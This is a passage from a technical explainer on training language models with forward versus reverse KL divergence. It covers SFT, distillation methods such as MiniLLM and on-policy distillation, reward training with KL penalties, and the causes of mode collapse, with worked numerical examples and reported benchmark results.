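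A second set of experiments trained the model on its own prefixes, keeping forward KL and changing only the target. Replacing the teacher's distribution with the geometric mixture raised average accuracy on MATH500 from 59.7 to 64.5 percent. This supports the view that a better target can help without a different divergence, although this target depends partly on the student and changes as the student learns.

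The best way to raise α with entropy differed between the two settings. For generating solutions in advance, the paper used the fourth root of the scaled entropy, so a scaled entropy of 0.1 gives the teacher a weight of 0.56. For training on the student's own prefixes, it used the square, so the same value gives a weight of 0.01. A constant α did worse than the best schedules in both settings.

A student can also be confidently wrong, and keeping the target close to the student might then preserve the error. The researchers tested prompts and partial solutions where the student had made confident errors, and the mixtures still did much better than the student and nearly as well as the teacher. But in all their experiments the student and teacher came from the same model family, and conflicts could be more serious between unrelated models.

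### Coverage as preparation for reward training

Training with forward KL tends to preserve every demonstrated behaviour, which helps if reward training comes next, because that stage can only strengthen answers the model sometimes gives.

Suppose demonstrators solve a type of problem by method A 95 percent of the time and by method B 5 percent of the time, and only B works on the hardest problems. A model that reproduces this split has a 96 percent chance of trying B at least once in 64 attempts. For a model whose training has reduced B to 0.01 percent, the chance is 0.6 percent. The two models could have the same accuracy on ordinary problems, and the difference would appear only when reward training reached the hard ones.

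*Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* connects this with theoretical results in which the number of samples reinforcement learning needs often depends on how well the starting model covers good answers. Minimising forward KL can improve that coverage. In the AIME results above, the teacher's solutions gave lower average accuracy than the student's but a higher chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, so average accuracy is a poor guide to coverage.

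The same argument is a reason not to weight the data too aggressively. Suppose a scorer gives method A 1.0 and method B 0.9. Reward weighting at β = 0.05 cuts B's share from 5 to 0.7 percent, and the chance that B appears at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96 to 37 percent. A filter that accepts any correct answer keeps both methods in their original proportions.

Developers now often combine SFT with reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) fine-tunes computer-operating agents on task records that a checker has verified. Each round of SFT restarts from the same base model and uses all the verified records so far. Reinforcement learning follows "to break through the capability plateau", with rewards from programs that check whether the agent completed its task.

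### What weighting can't do

A developer must judge answers to choose F, and mistakes in that judgement affect the target. The earlier scorer gives 1 to correct answers but 1.2 to the 5 percent of answers that are wrong and look impressive. A filter that accepts scores of 1 or more leaves 5.6 percent of the accepted answers wrong. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises this to 56 percent, because an impressive wrong answer is chosen whenever one appears. Reward weighting at β = 0.05 gives 76 percent, as reward training does. A simple filter is safer here because it doesn't favour one accepted answer over another.

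Weighting also can't directly lower the probability of a wrong answer. A discarded answer has no effect on training, so its probability falls only as a side effect of raising the others, and it may not fall at all. Tajwar and colleagues found that SFT on the preferred answer in each pair also raised the probability of the rejected one. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, Z(x) is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

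Penalising wrong answers with negative weights leaves the loss without a lower bound. A weight of −1 adds log π for the wrong answer, which falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. Training can then keep lowering the loss by making that answer less probable, regardless of what happens to the good ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that removing negative examples restores a bounded objective, with the drawback that the model stays closer to the source of its data.

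Developers can still learn something from errors by having an expert show how to recover from them. Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMix*, apply this to agents that complete tasks over many steps:

1. The model being trained proposes an action, and a judge (usually the expert model) decides whether it makes progress.
2. If the judge accepts the action, the agent carries it out. If not, the expert supplies another one, and the task continues from there.
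3. After a rejected action, the system also tries that action separately and records what happens.
4. The expert demonstrates the right next action in every recorded situation, including those that follow mistakes.
5. SFT on these demonstrations gives less weight to steps where the model's own action was acceptable.

The wrong action serves only as context, so training doesn't make it more probable. The method also supplies demonstrations for situations that follow the model's own mistakes, which ordinary SFT doesn't cover. Hsieh and colleagues report that it beats training on expert demonstrations by up to 8 percentage points on AppWorld and 10 on AutomationBench, two tests of agents that use software. Those gains come from the whole procedure, including the extra expert actions, not just the weights.

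Finally, weighting cannot add good answers that nobody demonstrated. If p(y|x) is zero, so is q(y|x), however large F is. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit for rare answers, because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n.

A developer can look for new answers by sampling from the trained model, filtering the results with a checker and training again. If the checker passes a random tenth of the wrong answers each time, a second round cuts the error rate in the 60/25/15 example from 1.7 to 0.2 percent. But if the checker always misses the same kind of error, the rate stays at 1.7 percent. Hsieh and colleagues add that a model may produce few successful attempts, and only on tasks it can already solve.

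Some gaps require new demonstrations. In the museum example, the staff never ask which museum a visitor means, so reweighting their answers can't add that question to the target. If a judge rejects every closing time as a guess, no data remain for the prompt. The developer has to write demonstrations that ask "Which museum?", or get them from another model.

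## The view that the divergence should be reversed

Filtering and weighting both require a person or a program to judge the answers. Some researchers avoid this by keeping imitation as the goal but reversing the divergence. Training then minimises KL(π‖p) instead of KL(p‖π), which lets the model leave out part of what the demonstrators do.

### The case for small models

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for language models. An open-ended request has far more kinds of answer than a small model can learn to produce well, but forward KL still forces the model to give each kind some probability. A model that can't keep the kinds apart puts probability on text that mixes them, as the two-token model did with "Paris, Italy". Under reverse KL, the model can drop the kinds it can't produce well and learn the others properly.

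If this is right, the direction should hardly matter for prompts with few possible answers, because even a small model can cover them all. Gu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with forward and reverse KL scoring similarly when the reference answer had five tokens or fewer and reverse KL scoring higher on longer answers. But every model did badly on the short answers, probably because most of the training answers were long, so this isn't a clean test. Sun also considers forward KL better suited to closed-ended tasks.

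### Finding the target's probabilities

Estimating reverse KL requires answers sampled from the model and the target's probability for each of them. A file of demonstrations doesn't include those probabilities, so most work on reverse KL concerns distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher that can compute the probability of any text. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities. If a commercial service returns only text, the developer can still use that text for SFT, but SFT minimizes forward KL.

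Human demonstrators can't say how likely they would have been to write a given answer, so that probability has to come from a substitute, such as a large model fine-tuned on their demonstrations. Gu and colleagues used teachers of this kind, fine-tuned on about 12,500 human-written answers. A student trained to match such a teacher also picks up whatever the teacher got wrong about the demonstrators.

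Another option is the classifier that Sun describes, often called a discriminator. If D(y) is the probability it gives to y being a demonstration, a perfect discriminator satisfies

log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)) = log p(y) − log π(y)

The right side, averaged over the model's answers, equals the negative of the reverse KL. A developer can therefore train the model to maximise the left side as a reward. Sun prints this objective with the sign reversed. The ratio changes whenever the model does, so training has to alternate between the two networks.

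A learned reward can also fill the gap. Zeng and colleagues describe a model of choice in which the demonstrators' distribution has the same form as the target of reward training, with a default distribution π₀ in place of the reference model. The developer looks for the reward r that makes the demonstrations most probable. This reward is β log(p/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. If reward training then uses r, with π₀ as the reference model and the same β, its target is p. The procedure thus minimises reverse KL to the demonstrators indirectly. Zeng and colleagues note that it assumes complete knowledge of the available choices, which for text means every possible answer.

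### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues had teachers with known probabilities, so they could work with reverse KL directly. In what follows, p is the teacher's distribution and π the student's. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on the human-written answers in the ordinary way, and keep the version with the lowest validation loss.
2. Generate an answer to each prompt, drawing each token from a mixture of 20 percent teacher and 80 percent student.
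3. Score each token by log p − log π, given the tokens before it. A token to which the teacher gives 40 percent and the student 10 percent scores log 4, or 1.39.
4. At each position, compute the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and lower it.
5. Average the scores of all later tokens, and make the current token more probable if that average is high and less probable if it is low.
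6. Reweight these updates to correct for the teacher's part in the sampling, and limit their size.
7. Add the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text, so that the student keeps its general abilities.

Step 5 is reinforcement learning with the teacher as the scorer. It is needed because each token the student generates also determines which prefixes it continues from later.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student and a 13-billion-parameter teacher on three sets of instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers, and each figure is the model's total score as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

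| Training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| Forward KL to the teacher's token probabilities | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| The teacher itself | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

MiniLLM closed roughly half of the gap between the best forward-KL student and the teacher. It was also better calibrated and more accurate than both distilled baselines on a yes-or-no reading test, answering 67.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.5 and 62.8 percent for the baselines.

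The students lost little variety by Gu and colleagues' measures. On the Dolly prompts, 99.0 percent of their four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99.5 percent after SFT. This percentage doesn't measure how many different answers a student gives to the same prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that one correct answer is enough for many applications.

Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, reveal a weakness in the objective. They used a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters and measured ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with the reference answer. The full method scored 24.6 on the Dolly test set. It scored 20.4 without the teacher's part in the sampling, and 14.7 when step 5 used a plain sum instead of an average. Reverse KL still fell during training in both cases. The students had learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings that the teacher gave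 a high probability.

Besides reversing the KL divergence, MiniLLM differs from its baselines by training mostly on text the student generated, so part of its lead could come from the student learning to continue its own prefixes.

### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, separated the two changes. Their method lets the developer choose whose answers supply the prefixes and, independently, which divergence to minimise at each token:

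1. Start from a student that has already been through SFT.
2. At each training step, let the student write answers to a batch of prompts with probability λ. Otherwise, take answers from a fixed dataset.
3. Run the teacher over these answers and record its next-token distribution at every position.
4. Compute the chosen divergence between teacher and student at each position, and average over the answer.
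5. Update the student to lower this average, treating the sampled answers as fixed text.

Because of step 5, training does not reward or penalize a token for the prefixes it leads to. Agarwal and colleagues consider this approach simpler and more stable than MiniLLM, which needs several techniques to keep training stable. The approach also allows hybrid objectives. With λ = 1 and forward KL at each token, the student learns to cover the teacher's next tokens, but on prefixes the student generated. This objective is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between complete answers.

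The researchers also tried a family of compromises, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with a mixture m = βp + (1 − β)π:

β KL(p‖m) + (1 − β) KL(π‖m)

Its gradients behave like those of forward KL when β is near 0 and like those of reverse KL when β is near 1.

The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. No divergence was best in every case.

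| Task | Forward KL compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|
| Summarising news | Mode-seeking divergences did better with sampled answers. The choice mattered little when the student always took its most probable token |
| English–German translation | Jensen–Shannon divergences beat both KLs, by less with a larger student |
| Grade-school arithmetic | Forward KL did well, and so did reverse KL, especially on a fixed dataset |
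| Following instructions | Reverse KL did much better on two test suites that were not part of training |

The source of the prefixes had a more consistent effect. Training on student-written answers generally worked better than training on fixed ones, and it improved on the starting student by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did. These results used forward KL for summaries and arithmetic, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence with β = 0.1, which is close to forward KL, for translation. Much of the benefit of on-policy training is therefore available without reversing the divergence.

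### Forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

By 2026, reverse KL on student-written answers had become a standard recipe, and researchers were trying to fix its side effects. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* measured one of them. Its teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5 percent of the tokens it wrote for competition mathematics problems. After distillation, the figure for a Qwen3-1.7B student was 6.8 percent. In mathematics, high-entropy positions are often where a solution can go several ways, so the student had lost many of the alternatives.

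The paper also tested the learning signal in a small simulation with 80 possible tokens and a student that could sample only its ten most likely tokens. The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's distribution was sharply peaked, and about 84 times when it was flatter. In the flatter case, the student's ten most likely tokens never stabilised.

The proposed remedy keeps reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which happens at 15 to 20 percent of tokens. The added term covers only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, to save memory and to avoid training the student on the teacher's rarest tokens.

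The next table compares three student models of 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on their own answers. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Forward KL only | Reverse KL only | Entropy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 67.2% / 85.0% | 67.8% / 84.8% | 68.7% / 87.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% / 67.5% | 39.1% / 70.0% | 41.9% / 75.0% |
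| AIME 2024 | 9.2% / 23.3% | 8.3% / 20.0% | 10.4% / 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% / 13.3% | 6.3% / 16.7% | 5.8% / 16.7% |

Forward and reverse KL differ very little here. Each year's AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so 3.3 points in the second figure is a single problem. Combining the two divergences works better than using either alone, mostly in the chance of solving a problem at least once. Compared with reverse KL over six benchmarks, the combination raised that chance by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

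Simply making the student less certain didn't work as well as the entropy-aware method. A bonus for high entropy kept the student about as uncertain, but the student scored only 66.9 percent on MATH500, and its probabilities were further from the teacher's at positions where the teacher was uncertain. A student trained with forward KL added at a random fifth of positions scored 67.3 percent.

### Diversity-aware reverse KL

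Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, trace the loss of variety to the gradient. For the logit of token k, the gradient of reverse KL is

πₖ [log(πₖ/pₖ) − KL(π‖p)]

whereas forward KL gives πₖ − pₖ. The factor πₖ at the front means that tokens the student considers improbable get almost no update. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this spares a small student the work of matching thousands of rare tokens, and Luong and colleagues credit reverse KL's advantage to it. The same factor makes a missed mode hard to recover. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives one of them 0.1 percent. The gradient that should raise this token's logit has a size of 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL.

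Overconfidence has a related cause. Let m be the token that comes next in the training answer, and put all other tokens in a second group. Reverse KL then splits into two parts, much as forward KL did earlier:

KL(π‖p) = KL between the groups' shares + (1 − πₘ) × KL within the other tokens

A student can shrink the second part by matching the teacher on the other tokens, or simply by raising πₘ so that the multiplier falls. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the student gives them 60, 10 and 30. The student already matches the teacher on the first token, so forward KL has zero gradient on that token's logit. Reverse KL has a gradient of −0.13 there, so training pushes the student above 60 percent. A small student never matches the teacher exactly on the other tokens, so this upward push never fully stops.

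Luong and colleagues replace the multiplier 1 − πₘ with a constant, 0.5 or 1, which removes the push. They trained every student on the same fixed answers with the same settings, so only the per-token divergence differs between the columns below. The scores are ROUGE-L, averaged over five sets of instructions.

| Student and teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Diversity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion from 1.5 billion | 16.7 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
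| GPT-2, 0.3 billion from 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion from 6.7 billion | 20.9 | 21.1 | 23.1 |

With the same GPT-2 teacher, the advantage of reverse over forward KL falls from 2.7 points to 1.0 when the student is about three times as large, which gives some support to the argument from limited capacity.

The diversity-aware loss increases diversity only slightly. The share of distinct word pairs in the students' answers was 0.600 with reverse KL, 0.622 with the diversity-aware loss and 0.755 with forward KL, so the new loss closed about a seventh of the gap between reverse and forward KL. The experiments also did not include on-policy training, the setting in which most developers now use reverse KL.

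### Which answers a small model keeps

All these methods concentrate the student on part of what the target does. Suppose the model can produce only one of several separate modes, with share s of the target's probability, and keeps the target's proportions within it. Its reverse KL is then −log s, as with Paris and Rome, because each answer y in the mode has probability π(y) = p(y)/s, which makes log π(y) − log p(y) equal to −log s for every answer it produces.

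*CoDMD* uses this result to explain why reverse KL makes video generators lose variety. The divergence is lowest for the mode with the largest share, so the model settles on the most common one.

In the 60/25/15 example, this is what a user would want. The reverse KL is 0.51 for the correct and brief answer, 1.39 for the verbose one and 1.90 for the wrong one, so the model always answers correctly and briefly. In a second example, 55 percent of demonstrators make the same mistake and the other 45 percent give the same correct answer.

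| Model's answer | KL(π‖p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the common mistake | 0.598 | 0 |
| Always the correct answer | 0.799 | 100% |

The model that minimises reverse KL is wrong every time. A perfect imitator would at least be right 45 percent of the time.

Over many prompts, the gains and losses from keeping only the most common answer can nearly cancel. Suppose 90 percent of demonstrations are correct on each of four-fifths of the prompts, and only 30 percent on each of the rest, where the wrong ones all give the same answer. A perfect imitator is right 78 percent of the time, and a model that keeps only the most common answer is right 80 percent. But the second model never solves the harder prompts, so later reward training would have no correct answers to reinforce there.

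The size of a mode depends on whether the model can spread probability over several wordings of the same answer. Suppose 70 percent of demonstrators are right but spread evenly over ten wordings, while the other 30 percent repeat one wrong sentence. A model that produces all ten correct wordings equally often has a reverse KL of 0.36. A model limited to a single wording has a reverse KL of 2.66 if it produces a correct one and 1.20 if it produces the wrong sentence, so minimising reverse KL selects the wrong sentence even though most demonstrators were right.

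Real students don't reproduce even one mode exactly. *CoDMD* gives the more general formula

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖pⱼ) − log sⱼ

where pⱼ is the target's distribution within mode j and sⱼ is that mode's share. The first term measures how badly the model imitates the mode, and over a long answer it can easily outweigh the second. Suppose a student's mismatch with the teacher averages 0.05 nats per token on proper answers of 200 tokens, which adds up to 10 nats. If the teacher returns an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, a student that always does so has a reverse KL of only 6.9. This may be part of the reason why Gu and colleagues' students drifted towards short and repetitive text when the safeguards were off. The objective favours answers that are common in the target and easy for the student to copy, and a mistake can be both.

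The 2026 revisions don't change this. The entropy-aware method restores forward KL only above an entropy of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the entropy of a split between two tokens is at most 0.69, so a disagreement between one right and one wrong token never reaches the threshold. Even above it, forward KL would only return the minority answer to the probability the teacher gives it.

The stand-ins for human probabilities also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives the mistake and the correct answer half the time each, a perfect discriminator assigns a reward of 0.10 to the mistake and −0.11 to the correct answer, because demonstrators make the mistake more often than the model does. A reward fitted to the same demonstrations is also higher for the mistake, by 0.20β, if the default distribution gives the two answers equal probability.

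Reversing the divergence selects answers by how common they are, so favouring the correct answer requires a reward that doesn't depend on frequency. Suppose a checker gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the mistake, and training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖p). A model limited to one answer then scores 1 − 0.799β if it is always right and −0.598β if it always makes the mistake, so being right scores higher for any β below about 5.

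Agarwal and colleagues combined on-policy distillation with a reward to train a student with 250 million parameters to summarise news. The distillation used a divergence close to reverse KL, and the reward came from a separate model that judged whether each summary followed from its article. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than those of its teacher, which was 12 times as large. When the researchers gave distillation more weight relative to the reward, the summaries overlapped more with the human-written ones, but the gain in consistency shrank.

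## The view that the target matters more than the direction of KL

In the last section, reversing the divergence changed a model's answers only when the model was too limited to match the demonstrators. Some researchers conclude that the target distribution matters more than the direction, and that reversing the divergence does not fix a bad target.

### One minimum for both directions

As the 7 × 8 example showed, a model that can represent p minimises both KL(p‖π) and KL(π‖p) at π = p. In the 60/25/15 example, reversing the divergence leaves the wrong answers at 15 percent.

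Suppose training starts from a better model, which is wrong 1 percent of the time and keeps the demonstrators' ratio of brief to verbose answers. Its forward KL is 0.277 and its reverse KL is 0.124. Reverse KL penalises the lower error rate less, and even a model that is never wrong has a reverse KL of only 0.163. But both divergences are above zero, so training on either one brings the errors back. The errors return more slowly under reverse KL, where the gradient that raises the wrong answer's logit has a size of 0.028, compared with 0.14 under forward KL.

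The match doesn't have to be exact. Pinsker's inequality applies to both directions of KL, so if some available model has a reverse KL of 0.005, the model that minimises reverse KL has an error rate within 5 percentage points of the demonstrators'.

Researchers have made the same argument about distillation. Luong and colleagues report that Wu and others (2025), whose AKL method blends forward and reverse KL, found that both converge to the same optimum with enough training, so any differences should appear mainly early on. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) also argue in *SelecTKD* that the various KL losses reach the same end point by different paths, and their student models performed similarly with all of them. They conclude that developers should focus less on how to measure divergence and more on which tokens a student should learn from. In *MaD-RL* (2026), models trained towards fixed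 targets also ended close to them whether the rewards were based on forward or reverse KL, with a remaining Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most about 0.05 out of a possible 0.69.

Luong and colleagues reply that the argument assumes the student has enough capacity and is trained until it reaches the minimum, and that real distillation often meets neither condition. In a small simulation, they fitted a teacher's distribution with both divergences. With 1,000 possible outputs, the two results were similar after 300 epochs (passes through the training data). With 50,000, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, reverse KL fit the teacher's distribution much better by then. The difference is in speed and not necessarily in the final result, but developers train for a limited number of steps, so speed can affect which model they get.

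Limited capacity is the more serious objection. In the earlier distillation example, the student's mismatch with its teacher added up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer. At that size, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on the student's error rate. The shared minimum is therefore a good guide for capable models and short answers, but a poor one for small students that write long answers.

### How a penalty shapes the target

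A difference in results between SFT and reward training could come from the direction of KL or from the target, because the two methods differ in both. SFT minimises a forward KL, while reward training with a KL penalty minimises a reverse one. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) described both differences. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from a distribution that puts all its probability on the demonstrated answer. Reward training with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse KL to a distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score.

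Loss of variety is the effect researchers most often blame on reverse KL. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, summarises the evidence from models trained with automatic checkers. These models solve more problems on the first attempt, but their chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts often falls, sometimes below that of the model before training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute it instead to the target.

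Their argument starts from the target of reward training, π_ref e^(r/β)/Z. For two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels from the ratio:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the target keeps the reference model's ratio, as it did for brief and verbose answers. Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem with algebra in 40 percent of its attempts, solves it with a diagram in 1 percent, and fails in the rest. A checker gives both solutions a reward of 1. As β approaches zero, the failures disappear and the target approaches 97.6 percent algebra and 2.4 percent diagrams, which is still a ratio of 40 to 1. Weakening the penalty can't change that ratio, so a model that matches the target perfectly still rarely draws a diagram.

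If two answers are equally probable under the reference model but have different rewards, the higher-scoring one is exp(Δr/β) times as probable as the other under the target, where Δr is the difference in reward. The table shows this ratio.

| β | Rewards differ by 0.01 | Rewards differ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

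GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a difference of one point in a hundred effectively eliminates the second answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

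### A penalty in the other direction

A developer could try to preserve variety by reversing the penalty. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π_ref‖π)

This penalty is mode-covering, but the objective as a whole is not a forward KL to the old target. Its optimum has a different form:

1. Only one part of KL(π_ref‖π) depends on the model, so the task is to maximise Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y).
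2. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has the same value, λ, for every answer:

   r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ

3. Solving for π(y) gives

   π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have the same multiplier, β/(λ − r), so this penalty also preserves the reference model's ratios between them. As β shrinks, λ approaches the highest reward, and the answer that earns it gets almost all the probability.

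In this example, the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. The next table shows the target's share for the answer with the lower reward.

| β | Penalty KL(π‖π_ref) | Penalty KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

Both columns fall towards zero, as GX-Chen and colleagues claim, but at very different rates. At β = 0.01, the slightly worse answer has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts with the forward penalty, and a 0.3 percent chance with the reverse penalty. The direction of the penalty therefore matters at intermediate strengths, which may help explain why published claims conflict. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports better accuracy and coverage with forward-KL penalties, while *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*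 (2026) concludes from one analysis that reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties all fail to prevent collapse.

### Changing the rewards

If the target causes the loss of variety, the remedy is a better target. From the ratio formula, two answers have equal probability in the target when

r₂ − r₁ = β log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It uses a good answer that has high probability under the reference model as an anchor, and raises the rewards of less likely good answers until the condition holds. In the geometry example at β = 0.01, adding 0.01 × log 40 to the diagram's reward raises it from 1 to 1.037 and moves the target from 97.6/2.4 to 50/50. If a prompt has no good answers, the target stays close to the reference model.

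GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to language models, on tasks with and without automatic checkers, and to models that design molecules. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality. MARA needed no separate measure of diversity and worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, whereas both penalties failed with the original rewards.

The formula also implies a risk, because a wrong answer that passes the checker counts as good, and the rarer it is, the larger its bonus. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 80 percent of the time and one wrong answer, which the checker accepts, 5 percent of the time. With equal rewards and a weak penalty, the target contains 6 percent wrong answers without MARA and 50 percent with it. The reference model's probability ratios carry some information about quality, so a method that flattens them depends more on its checker.

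### Variety lost during training

The target doesn't explain everything, since some developers train with no KL penalty. Without one, if every correct answer scores 1, a model that always gives the same correct answer does as well as one that gives many. The objective has no unique target, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this path in a model with one logit per answer. When training maximises the average reward, the logit of answer i rises at the rate

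π(yᵢ) × (reward of yᵢ − average reward)

The factor π(yᵢ) favours answers that are already common. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40 percent of the time, a second correct answer 20 percent and a wrong answer 40 percent. The average reward is 0.6, so the two correct answers' logits rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08. The gap between them widens although both have the same reward.

Following these equations until accuracy reaches 99 percent gives a split of 88/11/1. The target with a KL penalty and the same accuracy would be 66/33/1. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the more common answer has 96 percent of the probability. With equal rewards, the ratio grows more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe, because the gap between each reward and the average shrinks as the wrong answers disappear. They also say that a KL penalty doesn't remove the pressure towards collapse.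 The penalty does counteract that pressure, since the penalised objective has its optimum at a ratio of 2 to 1.

Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its current probability, estimated from how often the answer appears in a group of samples. Training then settles where probability is proportional to reward, which is 50/50/0 in this example. They tested the method on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions. A standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, while theirs found them all and cut the distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

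Random noise in training can have a similar effect. Huang, Yan and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with no preference among them. Its parameters don't change on average, but its expected entropy falls under mild conditions. For example, if a model splits its answers 50/50 and an update is equally likely to make the split 60/40 or 40/60, the average split is still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. The next round of samples comes from the changed model, so these drops in entropy accumulate.

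A KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point limits this drift. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety declines continuously without the penalty. With it, the model keeps some variety but reaches lower accuracy on the training tasks, because the penalty also suppresses correct steps to which the original model gave low probability.

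### A target the model can't reach

Dymetman examines what happens when rewards are only 0 or 1 and the model can't represent its target. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Among all distributions that produce only correct answers, it is the closest to the reference model, measured by KL(π‖π_ref).

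Training can't minimise the reverse KL to the filtered model directly, because a softmax model always leaves some probability on wrong answers, which makes the divergence infinite. Developers can only approach the filtered model by lowering β, and the β they need depends on the reference model. For a target that is right 90 percent of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

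Lowering β causes trouble when the model can't follow the target. Suppose the reference model is right 35 percent of the time, and the developer can reach only two models:

- The varied model gives many different answers and is right 90 percent of the time. Its KL from the reference model is 0.8, so its objective is 0.9 − 0.8β.
- The repetitive model always gives the same correct answer, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.25 percent. Its KL is −log 0.0025, or 6.0, so its objective is 1 − 6β.

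The repetitive model wins whenever β is below 0.019, because its advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in KL. The filtered model would beat it at every β, with an objective of 1 − 1.05β, but it isn't available. Dymetman argues that real language models are often in this position. A model can repeat one correct answer by memorising a single sequence of tokens, but to match the filtered model it has to get the probabilities right wherever correct answers diverge.

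Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model produces valid sequences about 35 percent of the time. The model being trained chooses its last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. The table shows the results of training it with weaker and weaker penalties.

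| β | Share of the most common sequence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the trained model mostly produces 000, 111 and 222, which it can do by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 and below, it almost always produces 000.

This result counts partly against the sceptics, because the direction of KL makes a large difference. Dymetman blames reverse KL for the collapse and recommends minimising the forward KL from the filtered model instead, which rewards covering all the valid sequences. SFT on the reference model's own correct answers minimises this forward KL. But in the three-token example, the best model by this measure writes a valid sequence only 39 percent of the time. It has the same problem as the model that mixed up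 Paris and Rome, and a user who needs valid sequences would prefer the model that always writes 000. When a model can't represent a target that is both varied and accurate, the direction of KL determines whether it loses variety or accuracy.

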